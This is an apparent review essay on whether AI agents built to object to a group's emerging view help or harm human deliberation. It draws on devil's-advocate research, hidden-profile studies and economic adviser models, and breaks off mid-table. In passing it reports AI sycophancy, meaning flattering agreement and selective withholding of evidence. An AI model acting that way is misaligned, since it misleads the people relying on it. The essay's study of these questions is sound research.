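# Do AI Agents That Voice Dissent Improve or Degrade Group Deliberation Among People?

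## What counts as AI dissent and how its effects are measured

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before they form a judgement or make a choice together. AI agents have begun to post in group chats, join meetings and comment on team decisions, and developers build some of them to object to what the group is coming to believe. AI dissent is a message from an AI participant that questions or argues against the view that a group or its majority is taking. Researchers are testing whether such messages make people reason better together or leave them less candid and less trusting.

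Suppose three colleagues are choosing between two job applicants in a group chat that includes an AI built on a large language model, like ordinary chatbots. Two of the colleagues lean towards the applicant with the longer record, and the third has typed very little. The AI then posts a message saying that the other applicant has already run a project much like the one the team is hiring for, and asks whether they are sure. Four different arrangements could have produced that message, and the chat would look the same in each case.

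### Four arrangements behind one objection

The AI may be a devil's advocate, a participant assigned to argue against a position whether or not it believes the objection. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave a language model this role. A prompt in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs the model to identify the applicant the group currently favours, pick a rival, and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. The model may not invent facts or claim that some qualities matter more than others. Which applicant it argues for depends on the group's preference, not on its own opinion of the applicants. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice* (2026), one reason to give this role to a machine is that people argue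 weakly for points they do not believe, and their colleagues may come to dislike them for trying.

Or the AI may object because it has compared the two applicants and judged the second to be better. This is the closest an AI comes to authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view, though it is an open question whether a language model holds views in the sense that a colleague does. Researchers can distinguish this case from devil's advocacy by keeping the facts about the applicants the same and reversing the group's leaning. A devil's advocate would switch sides, while an AI reporting its own assessment should still favour the same applicant. The exception is an AI prone to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy, which may drop the objection altogether.

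In relayed dissent, a human member privately sends the AI an objection, which the AI rewords and posts as its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, built such a system for groups with three senior members and one junior. Only the junior knew about the private channel. When the junior sent nothing, the AI posted a counterargument of its own, so that the seniors could not tell which messages originated with a person. Because this concealment depends on the AI regularly posting its own dissent, the system always mixes relayed and AI-generated objections.

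Finally, the AI may be acting out a contrarian persona, a set of instructions that makes it challenge and question throughout a conversation. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, describe their persona as task-relevant and constructive, but their published prompt calls for replies that are "blunt, abrupt, mildly dismissive", with occasional annoyance or indifference. Lee and colleagues' AI, by contrast, acknowledges the other person's point of view before offering a gentle counterargument, usually as a question. Results from the contrarian persona partly reflect the effects of rudeness, so applying them to an AI that asks one polite question about an applicant would need justification.

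### Groupthink, compliance and the hidden profile

Three ideas from social psychology describe what may be wrong with the two colleagues' agreement in the first place.

Groupthink is poor decision making that results when members of a group value agreement over critical examination. Irving Janis, the Yale psychologist who did most of the early research, based the idea on American foreign-policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. The symptoms he listed included members censoring their own doubts and groups taking silence for consent. One of his remedies was to appoint a different devil's advocate at each meeting. The term is still useful for naming this failure, but less useful for explaining it. The theory is well known, but when Park reviewed the research in 1990, he found sixteen empirical studies and only partial support for Janis's hypotheses.

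Compliance means that an individual member agrees in public while disagreeing in private. Lee and colleagues take the idea from two psychologists. Herbert Kelman tied it to power, since people go along to avoid trouble or earn a reward, and Serge Moscovici tied it to pressure from a majority. If the third colleague types "fine by me" while preferring the other applicant, they are complying, but a reader can't tell that from the transcript.

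A hidden profile is a task in which group members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Research on it goes back to a 1985 paper by Garold Stasser and William Titus. Suppose three colleagues are choosing between two applicants. The first applicant has three strengths, and all three colleagues know all of them. The second has six, but each colleague knows only two, and no two colleagues know the same ones. Each colleague compares three strengths with two and prefers the first applicant. If they pooled what they know, they would see that the second applicant is stronger, with six strengths to three.

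Each person in that example reasons sensibly from the facts they have and has no objection to hold back. An AI that had read all three files could correct the decision just by supplying facts, which is different from helping a frightened junior member feel able to speak. The task in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* also divides its facts into private and public ones, and the prompt instructs the model not to mention which are which.

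### How researchers score the effects

Decision accuracy is how often, or how closely, a decision matches a known correct answer. In a hidden profile, researchers check whether the group picked the better applicant. Yan and colleagues used a graded measure for one of their tasks, a standard exercise in which participants imagine they have survived a winter plane crash and rank twelve salvaged items by usefulness. Their rankings are compared with an expert ranking, so someone who ranks the compass third when the experts put it eleventh is eight places off. Participants ranked the items alone before and after the discussion, and their score was how much closer they moved to the expert ranking. The score therefore measures how much individuals improved, which may not match how well the group would have decided jointly.

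Many decisions have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. This was true of the promotion and contractor choices that Lee and colleagues gave their groups, so they asked participants how satisfied they were with the outcome and how valid they found it. Those ratings measure perceived quality, and a confident group caught in groupthink would presumably rate itself highly. Accuracy can also improve without anyone reasoning better, if the AI names the right applicant and the group defers to it.

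Discussion quality is a score given to a transcript for qualities such as reasons offered, engagement with others and synthesis of ideas. Yan and colleagues had two raters, who did not know which groups contained an AI, score each chat from 1 to 5 on how well members shared ideas, engaged with one another and progressed towards a synthesis. The raters agreed well with each other. The scale may be unfair to dissent, because a group must reach "a clear, well-reasoned consensus" to earn a 5 for synthesis, so three people who argue carefully but remain divided cannot get the top score. The engagement scale partly offsets this by giving credit for constructive criticism. But raters who cannot tell the AI from the people will also score the AI's own messages, and a member who dismisses ideas lowers the engagement score even if everyone else reasons well.

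Political scientists have an older instrument, the Discourse Quality Index. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, derived it from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of what a fair exchange of reasons requires, and meant it for many settings, from parliamentary debates to focus groups. Coders take one speech at a time and score it on seven indicators:

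- whether the speaker could take part without disruptive interruption;
- how completely the speaker justified a demand, from 0 for no reason to 3 for at least two complete justifications;
- whether the justification appealed to group interests or to the common good;
- respect for the groups that a policy would help;
- respect for other speakers' demands;
- respect for counterarguments, from 0 for ignoring them to 3 for explicitly valuing them;
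- constructive politics, where holding one's position scores 0 and a mediating proposal that fits the agenda scores 2.

Two coders who applied it to a 1998 House of Commons debate agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgements. All 56 speeches scored 0 for constructive politics because every speaker stuck to their initial position.

Under this scheme, a devil's advocate could score well on justification but would score 0 on the last indicator for objecting as assigned. Coders also skip any passage that makes no demand, including clarifying questions, so the contributions of an AI that only asks questions might go almost entirely unscored. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. The index does not measure authenticity, since coders cannot observe whether speakers mean what they say, and it does not assess the substance of arguments. Its scores therefore do not distinguish authentic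 dissent from an assigned objection, or a sound reason from a bad one expressed fluently.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted the index to three-person online chats. They replaced the participation code with one for conversational engagement and had a language model score each relevant message three times. A group's score was the average across its messages. Automation makes it practical to score hundreds of transcripts, but the adapted index, like the original, gives higher scores to people who move towards agreement.

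Psychological safety is members' belief that they can speak up, disagree or admit mistakes without being punished. Researchers usually measure it with a seven-item questionnaire that Amy Edmondson published in 1999. Respondents use a seven-point scale to answer questions such as whether the team tends to hold a mistake against the person who made it and whether taking a risk in the team is safe.

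The questionnaire measures how safe people feel but doesn't show whether anyone withheld an objection. People can feel safe when they have nothing to object to, and those who feel uneasy may speak up anyway. A low score can also accurately reflect how a teammate behaved. Another item is about whether any teammate would deliberately undermine one's efforts, and someone who has just spent ten minutes with a dismissive contrarian could reasonably be unsure. A count of withheld objections would complement the questionnaire. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), a study of teams of language models, reports a withholding rate, which is how often agents that disagree with the team stay silent. To measure this in people, researchers would need to collect private opinions before the discussion and compare them with what each person then said. Yan and colleagues collected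 private answers beforehand but did not include withheld disagreement among their outcomes.

Participation is easier to observe. Lee and colleagues counted the messages and characters each member typed. These counts do not depend on anyone's memory or mood, but they measure only volume, so a member who spends the session rebutting the AI's objections will look very engaged. They also do not show whether a contribution changed anything. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* treats it as a separate failure when an agent states its dissent and the others keep their answers.

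Researchers measure satisfaction by asking people how they found the process, the outcome or the teamwork. The scale that Yan and colleagues used includes the statement that online teamwork promotes creativity, which measures people's opinion of online teamwork in general much more than their satisfaction with their own group. A more serious problem is that people can be satisfied with a group that decides badly, as when groupthink makes a discussion comfortable.

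Trust in the AI is easily confused with trust among the people in the group. Lee and colleagues asked participants to rate the AI's cooperation, quality and fairness, and their satisfaction with it, which bears on trust in the AI. Members could think well of the AI and still become warier of one another, particularly if they suspect that a colleague is speaking through it. High trust in the AI helps only if its objections are good.

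### Reading a standardised coefficient

These scales have different ranges, so researchers often convert the scores to a common unit. They subtract the sample's average from each score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The average becomes 0, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it. A standardised coefficient is the difference between two conditions, measured in standard deviations.

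In a creative writing task, Yan and colleagues estimated psychological safety at 0.187 in all-human groups and −0.484 in groups where one of the three members was a contrarian AI. The coefficient is the difference, −0.671. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a person from the middle of the range to roughly the 25th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.007 to −0.334, so the true drop could be fairly modest or very large.

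The figure of −0.671 applies only to the creative writing task, which the statistical model uses as its reference point while letting the effect differ from task to task. The main text gives the figure without naming the task, so readers could easily mistake it for the effect of contrarian AI in general. Cohen's d, a similar and common measure, is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. Li and colleagues report d = 0.31 for discourse quality, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Readers can't tell from either number how many points people moved on the original scale, or whether the movement matters in practice.

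### Two rival answers

An AI's objection may lead people to reconsider a choice they were drifting into, and make it easier for people with doubts to speak up. But people who must keep answering an AI's objections may grow tired and guarded, and say less of what they think.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) presents a hypothetical model with two feedback loops. In the virtuous loop, a moderate amount of challenge improves decisions, which makes the group more satisfied, so it keeps using the AI. In the vicious loop, too much challenge overloads people and worsens the mood of the group. Satisfaction falls, members no longer want to use the AI, and their decisions get worse.

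In both loops, decision quality and satisfaction rise or fall together, which is doubtful. One outcome can improve while another worsens. Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, reports that relaying a junior member's objections raised participation but lowered psychological safety. A group might likewise make better decisions but be less satisfied. Three colleagues filling one vacancy could reasonably accept that trade-off, but they might not if they had to keep working together for years with the AI in the chat.

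## How an objecting AI could help or harm a group

When the AI in the hiring chat asks the three colleagues whether they are sure, its message can change the decision only if one of them responds by mentioning a fact, admitting a doubt, or going back to the files. Each proposed benefit of AI dissent depends on one of these responses, and each proposed harm comes from one of them failing. Most of these ideas come from research on human dissenters, and some depend on the dissenter being human.

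### How an objection could improve the choice

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes a habit that stops groups from pooling what they know. Members often compare preferences before they compare facts. If three colleagues choosing between applicants all arrive preferring the same one, they discover within a minute that they agree and stop discussing.

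The other habit is to favour facts that everyone already knows. If each of the three members has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up about 66% of the time, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. People also mention and repeat facts that support their own preference more than facts that count against it. The group is therefore less likely to discuss the second applicant's strengths, because only one person knows each of them and that person prefers someone else.

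An objection could work against both habits. It delays the vote, so the discussion runs longer and more facts come out. It also gives people a reason to mention facts they had been leaving aside. If the AI names the second applicant, and each of the three colleagues then mentions the two good things they know about her, the group sees six strengths against three, even if the AI knew none of the six.

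Some social psychologists also hold that dissent leads a group to search more widely. Serge Moscovici argued that a minority view sets off a validation process, in which people check the evidence for both their own position and the minority's. Charlan Nemeth argued that dissent also stimulates divergent thinking, so that people consider options neither they nor the dissenter proposed. On this account, even a mistaken objection can help. An AI that argues for a weak third applicant might prompt the group to look further and choose the second. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues predicted that dissent would help when nobody in the group preferred the right answer, and their experiment with human groups supported the prediction.

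It is less clear that an AI can set off the same process. A lone human dissenter has influence partly because members wonder why someone would persist knowing that everyone else disagrees, and they may conclude that the person has noticed something. When an AI persists, members can more easily assume that somebody told it to, and they may then see nothing to check.

The remaining benefit is to the third colleague, who has typed very little. Once the AI has objected, this colleague can voice a doubt by joining an existing objection instead of standing alone against the other two. A junior member in one of Lee and colleagues' groups said that because the AI dissented too, "I wasn't the only one who stood out". Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s suggest that such an ally can help even when it is wrong, as long as it breaks the unanimity. But the AI has no vote in most of these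 systems, and it won't back anyone up after the meeting. If the two senior colleagues don't count it as part of the group, they still see the group as unanimous.

### Sparing people the cost of objecting

The most distinctive argument for using a machine is that it can spare people the social risk of dissenting. Wang and Kuang (2026) make this argument in *Beyond One User and One Model* for teams of researchers who interpret interviews together. They write that challenging a colleague's reading carries "steep interpersonal risk", especially in a hierarchy. If the system raises the disagreement as a routine part of the work, no member has to take that risk.

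An AI has no friendships or promotion prospects in the team to lose by objecting. This argument applies at the top of a hierarchy as well as at the bottom. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed people at a large technology company whose teams had an AI agent in their chats. One manager imagined doing something "not great" in the team chat that only the agent would be willing to point out, and thought it would be good for the agent to do so.

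An AI that raises its own objections spares people the risk of voicing them, but it may not raise the objection that someone in the room is holding back. Relayed dissent, in which the AI passes on a member's objection, is meant to solve this problem, but a junior member who is outnumbered can also be wrong. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed such a relay in *Amplifying Minority Voices* but acknowledged that amplifying minority opinions without validating them may introduce new biases.

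When a junior colleague risks her standing to say that the group is making a mistake, the others can also infer that she means it and thinks the point is worth the risk. An AI's objection carries no such risk, so it doesn't give them this evidence. They have to judge it entirely on its content, which is fine if they read it carefully but makes it easier to dismiss if they were looking for a reason to ignore it.

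An AI's objection usually changes a decision only if someone takes it up, and that person then has to disagree openly with colleagues. This is probably easier than being the first to object, but it still carries some social risk. People may also suspect whoever set up the AI. Wang and Kuang themselves warn that the person who controls the model can come to dominate the discussion, and a team that believes its manager wrote the prompt has good reason to treat the objection as the manager's. The AI's freedom from social risk therefore seems to be a strong reason to use it to raise objections, but a much weaker reason to expect people to weigh them.

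### How the same message could do harm

An objection to a plan is also a judgement on the people who made it. If members expect a challenge to every half-formed idea, they will post fewer of them. That would be a serious loss in a hidden profile, where the useful fact is often something its owner thinks barely worth mentioning. One person whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed felt a need to be "super positive all the time" because the agent might otherwise complain. The parallel is loose, since that agent commented on people's tone and was not built to oppose the group's decisions, but people might respond to an AI dissenter in the same way. Some teams in the study also took sensitive matters, including hiring, to chats that the agent could not see. If a group did this with an AI dissenter, the AI could not object to the decisions made there.

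The AI also takes up turns, both with its own messages and with the replies they draw. Lee and colleagues' system posted after every eight human messages. If two of every eight human messages are replies to the AI, the exchange with it makes up three of every nine messages, or a third of the conversation. That may be the most useful third when the objection is good, but a poor objection leaves the group less time for the facts that its own members hold.

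Group members may also discount an AI's objections. If the AI objects on a schedule, its objections give no indication of whether the group is wrong this time, so members can sensibly learn to skip them. But they will then also skip the ones that matter. Some people discount an objection from the start because it came from an AI. A senior participant in Lee and colleagues' experiment said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

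When people discount an AI's objections, they can end up discounting a person's too. In relayed dissent, where a junior speaks through the AI, a senior who ignores the AI also ignores the junior, and neither the senior nor anyone else can see that a colleague's objection has been dismissed. This could also happen without a relay. A junior who raises a doubt after the AI has raised a similar one may seem to be repeating the AI, even if she reached the view days earlier and for better reasons.

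The last harm is that people leave the objecting to the AI. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a study of people working in pairs with a human or an AI partner, points out that delegating to an AI carries fewer interpersonal risks, since there is no relationship or social standing to protect. This makes it easier for an AI to dissent, which is the main benefit, but it also makes it easier for everyone else to stop dissenting. One of Qadri and colleagues' interviewees described a "bystander effect" after the agent began replying to requests for help. Colleagues saw a reply, assumed that someone was dealing with the problem, and said nothing. If members come to treat criticism the same way, the group will rely on one model to find problems that several people would otherwise have looked for.

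So the theory makes opposite predictions about the third colleague. The AI's objection might make it easier for her to speak, or it might persuade her that she doesn't need to. The theory doesn't support even a guess about which is more likely, but it plausibly matters whether the AI has raised the same doubt she has. If it has, she can let the message stand and keep quiet. If it has raised a different one, she won't be dissenting alone and still has something to add.

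### What an objection is worth, in invented numbers

Whether an objection helps or harms a group depends a lot on who is objecting to whom, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a group chooses between two options and its majority is right 70% of the time.

If an agent objects to every majority, its objection is no evidence that the majority is wrong. If the group had a 30% chance of being wrong before the objection, that chance is still 30% afterward.

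Suppose the majority is wrong in 30 of 100 decisions, and an agent objects to 80% of the wrong decisions and 30% of the right ones. It objects to 24 wrong decisions and 21 right ones, so the majority is wrong in 53% of the cases where the agent objects. That leaves 6 wrong decisions and 49 right ones, so the majority is wrong in 11% of the cases where the agent is silent. Yet a group that reversed its choice after every objection would be right only 73% of the time, because it would keep 49 right decisions and fix 24 wrong ones. That is three percentage points better than ignoring the agent.

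Designers mostly want the group to look again, which is different from switching sides. Let any objection prompt a review, and suppose the review corrects a share *c* of wrong majorities and overturns a share *d* of right ones. With the agent that always objects, the change in accuracy is

0.3*c* − 0.7*d*

If *c* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.1, the group's accuracy rises by 2 percentage points solely from reviewing its decisions, since the objections contained no information. But a group that is right 90% of the time has fewer errors to correct and more good decisions to spoil, so the same review lowers its accuracy by 6 percentage points.

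| Majority is right | Agent objects | Accuracy if the group always reverses | Accuracy if the group reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | every time | 30% | 72% |
| 70% | selectively | 73% | 75% |
| 90% | every time | 10% | 84% |
| 90% | selectively | 71% | just under 90% |

An agent that always objects improves a group's accuracy only if *c* divided by *d* exceeds the odds that the group was right initially. Those odds are 7 to 3 for the weaker group and 9 to 1 for the stronger one. Whether the ratio can be that high depends on how objections affect people. If an objection brings out unshared facts, and the full set of facts favours the right answer, wrong majorities should give way more easily than right ones. If it merely wears people down, *c* and *d* will be about equal, and the agent will make any group that is usually right less accurate.

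The formula is also a reason for caution about laboratory tasks. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report that in the original hidden-profile experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups who had to pool their facts chose the best option only 18% of the time. With *c* and *d* as before, a group with that success rate would gain about 23 points from constant objections. A devil's advocate tested on such tasks has many errors to correct, but there may be very few in a competent team's familiar work.

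The arithmetic so far also leaves out the members who stop objecting. Suppose human dissent had been preventing 3 wrong decisions in every 100 in the weaker group, and that dissent stops when the AI is added. The group now starts from 67%. Reviewing the decision after every AI objection brings it back to about 70%, its level without the AI.

### Economic models of disagreement

Economists have studied the related question of when a decision maker gains from an adviser who disagrees. Their models are useful here mainly because they make explicit what the gain depends on, and much of it depends on the adviser wanting something.

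*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a manager who must choose a number, such as a budget, and does best if it matches an unknown true value. Her adviser wants the same thing. The two differ only in what they expect the true value to be, and each knows what the other expects. The adviser can look for evidence, and working harder makes him more likely to find it but is a greater burden to him. He can show or hide any evidence he finds, but he cannot fake it.

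Disagreement makes this adviser work harder for two reasons. First, he wants to persuade the manager. Suppose he expects the right budget to be 20 units higher than she does, and the evidence would deserve as much weight as their prior opinions. Once both have seen it, their disagreement shrinks to 10. The model's penalty is the square of the error, so the penalty he expects from what he sees as her mistaken opinion falls from 400 to 100. An adviser who agreed with her from the start would gain nothing this way. Second, he wants evidence to show her, because if he has none, she will wonder whether he is hiding evidence for a lower figure and will set the budget lower than she otherwise would.

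The adviser does hide some evidence that would move the manager further from his view, and he hides more as their disagreement widens. Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is still better than none, because a small difference of opinion causes very little hiding and a worthwhile amount of extra effort. However, the manager must keep the final decision, because an adviser who can set the budget himself has nobody to persuade.

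Che and Kartik also prove that if the adviser's chance of finding evidence is fixed, the best adviser is one who shares the manager's opinion, since he discloses everything he finds. An AI with no stake in the budget is closer to this case, because its developer decides how many documents it reads and how long it runs, and disagreeing with the group doesn't make it search harder. A devil's advocate prompt that asks only for reasons in favour of the rival applicant therefore leads to the one-sided disclosure that comes with disagreement, without the incentive to search harder that was supposed to make up for it.

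The like-minded adviser in the model reports unwelcome evidence in full, but a real chatbot may not. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that sycophancy leads an AI to disclose information selectively, so an AI can withhold evidence even when it has no interest in the outcome. The model's result favouring like-minded advisers is therefore of little help in choosing between an AI told to object and one inclined to flatter. Instructions can also partly substitute for motives, because an AI told to argue for the second applicant may look for facts that it would otherwise have left out. And an objection that shakes the manager's confidence might make her colleagues work harder, because they would then need to persuade her. Che and Kartik don't analyse that case, but it relies on the same incentive, applied to people who have a stake in the decision.

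The adviser in the model cannot falsify evidence. That assumption applies poorly to a language model, which can fluently state something untrue, so the group would need to be able to check what the AI tells it.

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, describe a different benefit of dissent. In their model, a decision maker picks a project and an implementer carries it out, and dissent means that the two prefer different projects. The decision maker needs the implementer's effort, but an implementer who prefers another project is hard to motivate with a choice that seems to reflect the decision maker's own preference. She therefore has reason to follow the objective evidence, which makes her choice more credible. The drawback is that the implementer may end up with work he dislikes and put less effort into it.

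Very little of that benefit applies to an AI that only comments. Nobody needs its cooperation, so the manager can overrule it without losing anything, and it puts no pressure on her to follow the evidence. The harm may carry over more than the benefit, because the people who have to carry out the plan will have read the AI's case against it.

The economic work most favourable to contrarians compares them only with advisers biased the other way, not with unbiased ones. Reiche's *When is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* defines a contrarian as an expert whose preferences lean against what the decision maker would have chosen anyway, and a conformist as one whose preferences lean towards it. The contrarian is better when the evidence is verifiable, because he has less incentive to hide unfavourable findings, and when only coarse information is available, because he gathers more of it. If the expert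 already knows everything, which is roughly the position of an AI that has read all the files, the conformist is better when middling outcomes are the most likely, as with the length of a routine project, and the contrarian is better when the truth probably lies at one extreme or the other. Both of these results assume that the possibilities are symmetrical. A developer who gives an AI the same contrarian instructions for every meeting ignores this difference between problems.

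Ivanik and Lukyanov (2025), in *Contrarian Motives in Social Learning*, drop the adviser and study people who choose one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose. Everyone wants to be right and also gets a bonus for picking the less popular option. The bonus is a constant *k* times the share of earlier people who chose the other way. If *p* is the share who chose an option, a person joins them only when they believe it is right with a probability of at least

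½ + *k*(*p* − ½)

With *k* at 0.5 and 80% of predecessors on one side, that comes to 65%, where someone who isn't contrarian would need only 50%. People who would otherwise follow the crowd have more reason to pay for information of their own, which keeps the group learning. But they also reject the majority view more often when it is right.

The learning benefit again belongs to people who decide whether to investigate, and a contrarian persona makes no such decision unless its developer has built one in. The threshold still helps interpret the persona's messages. An agent that is biased against the majority view will object on weak grounds, so its objections deserve less weight. Its agreement deserves more weight, because it needs stronger grounds to agree. A devil's advocate whose prompt requires it to object every time can never offer the group that agreement.

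## What experiments with human dissenters found

Designers who build an AI to object to a group rely largely on research in which the dissenter was a person. Some of those studies measured whether people stopped going along with a majority. Others counted the thoughts people had in response to dissent, and fewer checked whether the group made a better decision. These findings are easily confused when cited, so knowing what each study measured is about as important as knowing its result.

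### What one ally does

In Asch's conformity experiments, a participant sat with a group of confederates and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People who judged the lines alone almost never got it wrong. But on most rounds the confederates all gave the same wrong answer first. The 123 participants whom Asch described in 1955 went along with them in 36.8% of those rounds. When one confederate gave the correct answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often.

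Asch also tested a confederate who broke with the majority by picking a line even further from the right length. Participants' errors still fell to 9%, and because his answer was wrong, they can't have got the right one by copying him. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Charlan Nemeth attributes the drop to the break in the majority's unanimity.

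In 1971 Vernon Allen and John Levine gave some participants an ally who wore very thick glasses, visibly failed an eye test, and then disagreed with the majority on questions of visual judgement. This ally reduced conformity, but less than an ally with normal eyesight did. Having an ally seems to help people resist a majority even if the ally's judgement is poor, and to help more if it is reliable.

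Asch's participants could already see the right answer, and the ally only made it easier to say. In a hidden-profile task, however, members usually have no unspoken objection that an ally could help them voice.

Moscovici's best-known experiment, from 1969, tested people who had no doubts about the majority view. Groups of six named the colour of blue slides, and two confederates in each group called them green. The other four members said "green" in about 8% of their answers when the confederates did so every time, and in about 1% when the confederates did so only some of the time. The task differs too much from Asch's for a strict comparison, but it seems far easier for dissenters to get people who already doubt the majority to say so than to change the minds of people who don't.

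### Giving someone the job of objecting

Groups left to themselves can agree on a wrong answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) reports on 100 online groups of people who discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Eleven groups agreed on the correct cards and thirteen agreed on wrong ones. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and more groups count as agreeing if these silent members are left out.

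One remedy is to assign someone to object. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups to work through a business case. Some groups discussed the case until they reached a consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which some members criticised a plan the rest had drawn up. The remaining groups used dialectical inquiry, in which members also had to build a rival plan on opposing assumptions and debate the two.

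Both kinds of organised disagreement led to better recommendations than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together. Research had therefore found a conflict between deciding well and feeling good about the group long before anyone tested AI dissenters. The comparison is limited because a business case has no correct answer, so "better" means that raters gave the recommendations higher scores.

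The evidence is less clear on which form of organised disagreement works best. Schweiger and colleagues found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse in 25 groups working on a complex planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). The devil's advocacy groups also took longer to produce their plans.

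Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined the results of many earlier studies. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, summarise his result as showing that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who weren't. In much of the research behind this result, one person working alone received an expert's plan, with or without a critique. That is a good test of whether criticism helps someone think, but it leaves out the colleagues who might resent the critic or stop talking.

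Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that techniques like devil's advocacy give a discussion more structure. If a group has to stop, hear a critique and revise its plan, the pause may do as much good as the critique. A team choosing between applicants might get the same benefit from a rule that everyone names two weaknesses in their favourite before voting. An experiment that compares an objecting AI with no AI at all can't separate the effect of the objections from the effect of the added structure.

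Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, writes that the results of research on devil's advocates are mixed and depend heavily on context, and that less of the research comes from organisations than from laboratories. That seems fair. Assigned criticism can improve a plan, but it can't be relied on to do so.

### Whether the dissenter has to mean it

Nemeth has made the best-known case against the devil's advocate. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (*Spirituality & Health*, 2018), she describes one of her experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each saw arguments that the researchers had written in advance and presented as coming from three other people. Two of the three agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some conditions the third, person B, argued for a high award. Participants learned either that this was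 B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

B made the same arguments in both conditions, so any difference in participants' responses had to come from what they believed about B. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these and coded each as the participant's own or a paraphrase of something already said. The devil's advocate mostly led people to find more support for the view they already held, instead of considering the case from other sides.

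This result might have depended on participants not knowing what the devil's advocate really thought. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore tested three kinds of advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one whose opinion contradicted the assigned position, and one whose opinion matched it. They also measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed, instead of their thoughts. The authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates.

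Surprisingly, the advocate who already held the dissenting view had less effect than someone who had simply disagreed, even though participants knew the advocate held that view. Sincerity doesn't seem to be enough if people know the role was assigned. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, Nemeth suggests that people can't properly argue with someone who is only playing a part. That may explain why pretence weakens an objection, but it doesn't explain this result very well, because the advocate wasn't pretending.

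These results fall well short of showing that dissent improves decisions. A list of thoughts shows what people considered, not whether they chose well. Finding more reasons for an opinion does no harm if the opinion is correct, and someone who considers six options may still pick the worst. Higher-rated solutions are better evidence, but they aren't decisions made by a group. As Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, people may respond differently to a dissenting opinion when they encounter it alone than when they discuss it in a group. Assigned dissent also did worse than authentic dissent in these results, but it could still be better than none.

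In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Eva Jochims and Dieter Frey found a similar ranking in groups whose members did talk to one another. They studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how strongly each group sought information that supported the option it favoured.

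Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than devil's advocacy did. Frey and Schulz-Hardt's (2001) review of their research on the bias likewise concludes that a devil's advocate reduces it, but less than genuine dissent does. Results from the 2002 experiment suggest that confidence partly explains the difference. A colleague who prefers the other applicant would plausibly make people doubt themselves more than one who is following instructions. But the experiment again measured how people searched for information, not how good their choice was.

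Real disagreement and a devil's advocate may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) studied groups that repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation of commitment, which means sticking with a losing course or putting even more into it, fell in groups whose members really disagreed and who also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role ensured that the group heard doubts some members already had. If so, although groups in which everybody agrees seem to need a devil's advocate most, the role would help them least.

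### How disagreement helps when everyone is wrong

The best evidence that dissent improves decisions comes from the hidden-profile experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. They asked groups of three students to choose one of four candidates for a job as a long-distance airline pilot. Candidate C had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while A, B and D each had four strengths and six weaknesses. When the researchers gave the full list of strengths and weaknesses to 71 other students, 87% chose C.

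Each of the three group members saw only part of the list. They all knew the four strengths of A, B and D, but the six weaknesses of each were split between them, two per member. They all knew C's three weaknesses and one of its seven strengths, and the other six strengths were split in the same way. Each member's notes therefore showed four strengths and two weaknesses for each of A, B and D, and three of each for C.

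The researchers asked people which candidate they preferred and then put them into groups according to their answers. Members discussed the choice from memory and had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
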